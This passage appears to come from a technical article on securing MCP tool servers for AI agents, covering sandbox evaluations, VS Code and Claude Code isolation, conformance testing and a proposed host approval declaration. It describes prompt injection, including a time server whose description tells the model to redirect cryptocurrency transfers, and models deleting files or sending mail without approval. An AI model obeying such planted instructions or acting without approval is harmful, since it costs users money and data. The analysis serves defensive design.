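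They report that 80.9% of the generated manifests were correct, but they contacted the developers of 96 servers and got only 21 verdicts. Two researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated versions matched exactly for 28. Most of the errors (23 of 29) were missing permissions, which could stop a server from working but wouldn't give it extra access.

The tests also included malicious servers. One posed as a Google Maps connector and switched to an attacker's address while running, but the sandbox allowed connections only to Google's address. Another tried to steal a private login key but couldn't reach the file. Two public test sets contained nine attacks that tried to use resources outside their permissions, and the sandbox stopped all nine. The design makes this result likely, and nine is a small sample, but the test confirms that the limits work without changes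 to the servers' code.

The sandbox didn't stop attacks that used permitted access. In one case, the description of a server for telling the time included instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server. Those transfers used an allowed connection. A database attack also succeeded because the server needed database access to work.

AgentBound added only a few hundred milliseconds when a server started and less than one millisecond to each later operation. The guarantee depends on Docker, which runs the containers, and on the Linux kernel. Protection may also be incomplete during installation, because AgentBound installs the server's package before it turns on the network limits. Packages from npm can run scripts as they install, so a malicious one might send data out during that time.

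### When a sandbox removes the prompt

VS Code also lets users sandbox local servers, but only on macOS and Linux. According to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the user can list the folders a server may write to and the internet domains it may contact. VS Code automatically approves tool calls from a sandboxed server because the server runs in a controlled environment.

Skipping the approval prompt for a sandboxed server removes protection against harmful actions that the sandbox allows. Suppose the freelancer lets her sandboxed file server write to a customer's folder. The server can't change files elsewhere on her laptop, but the model can use it to delete the signed contract in that folder without asking her. If she also lets a sandboxed mail server contact its delivery service, the model can send email without her approval. A host should skip the prompt only if nothing the server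 can do inside the sandbox would need approval.

Reading is less restricted than writing. The configuration has a list of files the server may not read but no list of files it may read, so the freelancer apparently has to name every private folder she wants to protect.

Microsoft may also have to change how it offers this feature. VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers* demonstrates it in the Local harness, the component that runs the agent. Microsoft plans to remove this harness in February 2027, and the replacement's portable configuration format doesn't support sandboxing individual servers.

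In Claude Code, the built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not file tools or MCP servers. It may stop a shell command from deleting a protected file while an MCP tool deletes the same file. Users who want one boundary around everything can run the whole application in a container, a virtual machine or what the documentation calls the sandbox runtime. The documentation describes Claude Code's automatic reviewer as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary", because it judges individual actions and doesn't confine the software that carries them out.

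### Why a host can't sandbox a remote server

A sandbox works because the operating system controls the programs running on its computer. The mail firm's server runs on the firm's computers, where the employee's host has no such control. With Docker's sandbox tool, only a packaged local server runs on the user's machine. If the user registers a remote address instead, Docker's gateway connects to the server, which keeps running elsewhere.

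The host can decide whether to connect to the mail server, which data to send and which token to attach. Once the host has sent the text of an email, it can't stop the firm from copying that text, so *P* in the definition has to include everything the firm could do with it.

A company that doesn't accept this can ask the mail firm for a package and run it in the company's own sandbox. The firm would still receive any email the package sends through the firm's delivery service, but the company could block the package's access to other data.

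### What a protocol can carry, require and test

MCP's designers can require hosts and servers to use a new field, but they can test that requirement only if another program could detect a violation.

The conformance rules of Model Context Protocol (MCP) require each MUST and SHOULD in a new proposal that changes observable behaviour to have either a test or a recorded reason for leaving the test out. One accepted reason is that the requirement concerns what a client displays or how a program works internally. If MCP required every approval prompt to show a tool's arguments, that requirement could therefore be binding and have no test. Failing a test for a SHOULD produces only a warning, and proposals that became final before the testing rule took effect don't need tests.

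Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires official SDKs to pass every applicable test for the top tier and 80% for the second. These percentages exclude tests that are pending, skipped or disputed. Carleton (2026), an MCP maintainer at Anthropic, has introduced hosted tests that developers can also run on deployed clients and servers. These can catch errors that a developer introduces when building on a good library, but only if the errors affect behavior the tests can measure.

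| Rule | Can a test of the messages detect a violation? | What enforces the rule during use? |
|---|---|---|
| A request's header and body must name the same tool | Yes, by sending a request in which they differ | The server |
| A server must reject a token issued for another server | Yes, by sending such a token | The server |
| A person should be able to refuse a call | No, because the message is the same either way | The host |
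| A tool labelled read-only changes nothing | No, because the change happens behind the server | A restricted account or sandbox |

Someone watching the host's screen can check whether a prompt appears, but this tests only one host with one set of settings. A server receiving a call from another host can't rely on the result.

### Should hosts declare that they ask?

If MCP adopted the capability that Yao and colleagues propose, which lets a host declare that it obtains human approval, a file server could handle a deletion as follows:

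1. If the host declares that it obtains approval, the server deletes the file.
2. If not, but the host can relay questions, the server asks the employee through elicitation.
3. If the host can do neither, the server refuses.

Revision 2026-07-28 already requires every request to include the client's capabilities, so the declaration could go there. Then the employee wouldn't have to approve the same deletion twice, and the server wouldn't reject a call she had just approved in the host.

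In this proposal, the host's code writes the capabilities, so a planted instruction can't produce a false declaration if that code works correctly. This is a clear improvement on confirmation flags such as `confirm=true`, which the model can set itself.

The server still can't verify the declaration. A host developer whose users complain about refusals could add the declaration without adding an approval prompt. Honest hosts could also make false declarations, because whether they ask for approval depends on their settings. Yao and colleagues found that Crush approves calls automatically when it runs without a user present, whereas Codex refuses them. If Crush always sent the same declaration, the declaration would be false in every unattended run. A host would have to decide for each call whether to include the declaration, and leave it out if the user had chosen "allow all" or the server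 was in a sandbox that skips prompts.

MCP would also need to define approval. The employee may have clicked "always allow" last week, or a language model may have approved the call for her. The declaration should count only if she saw this call and its arguments. Otherwise, the server might skip its own confirmation prompt even though nobody had looked at the path.

Such declarations have a precedent. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI MCP Sandbox-State Metadata* (2026) describes how Codex tells MCP servers about its current sandbox. In his sample code, a server refuses to write outside the folders that Codex lists as writable, unless Codex reports that it has full access. If the user changes her permissions during a session, later calls carry the new state. An approval declaration would also need to stay current throughout a session.

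Whether the proposal makes deletions safer depends on what the server does now. A server that deletes files without asking would be no less safe if it refused hosts that make no declaration. A server that always asks the employee could become less safe, because a false declaration from the host would lead it to skip the question. For deletions that would do serious damage, that server should keep asking on its own web page or require a signed approval for the specific call.
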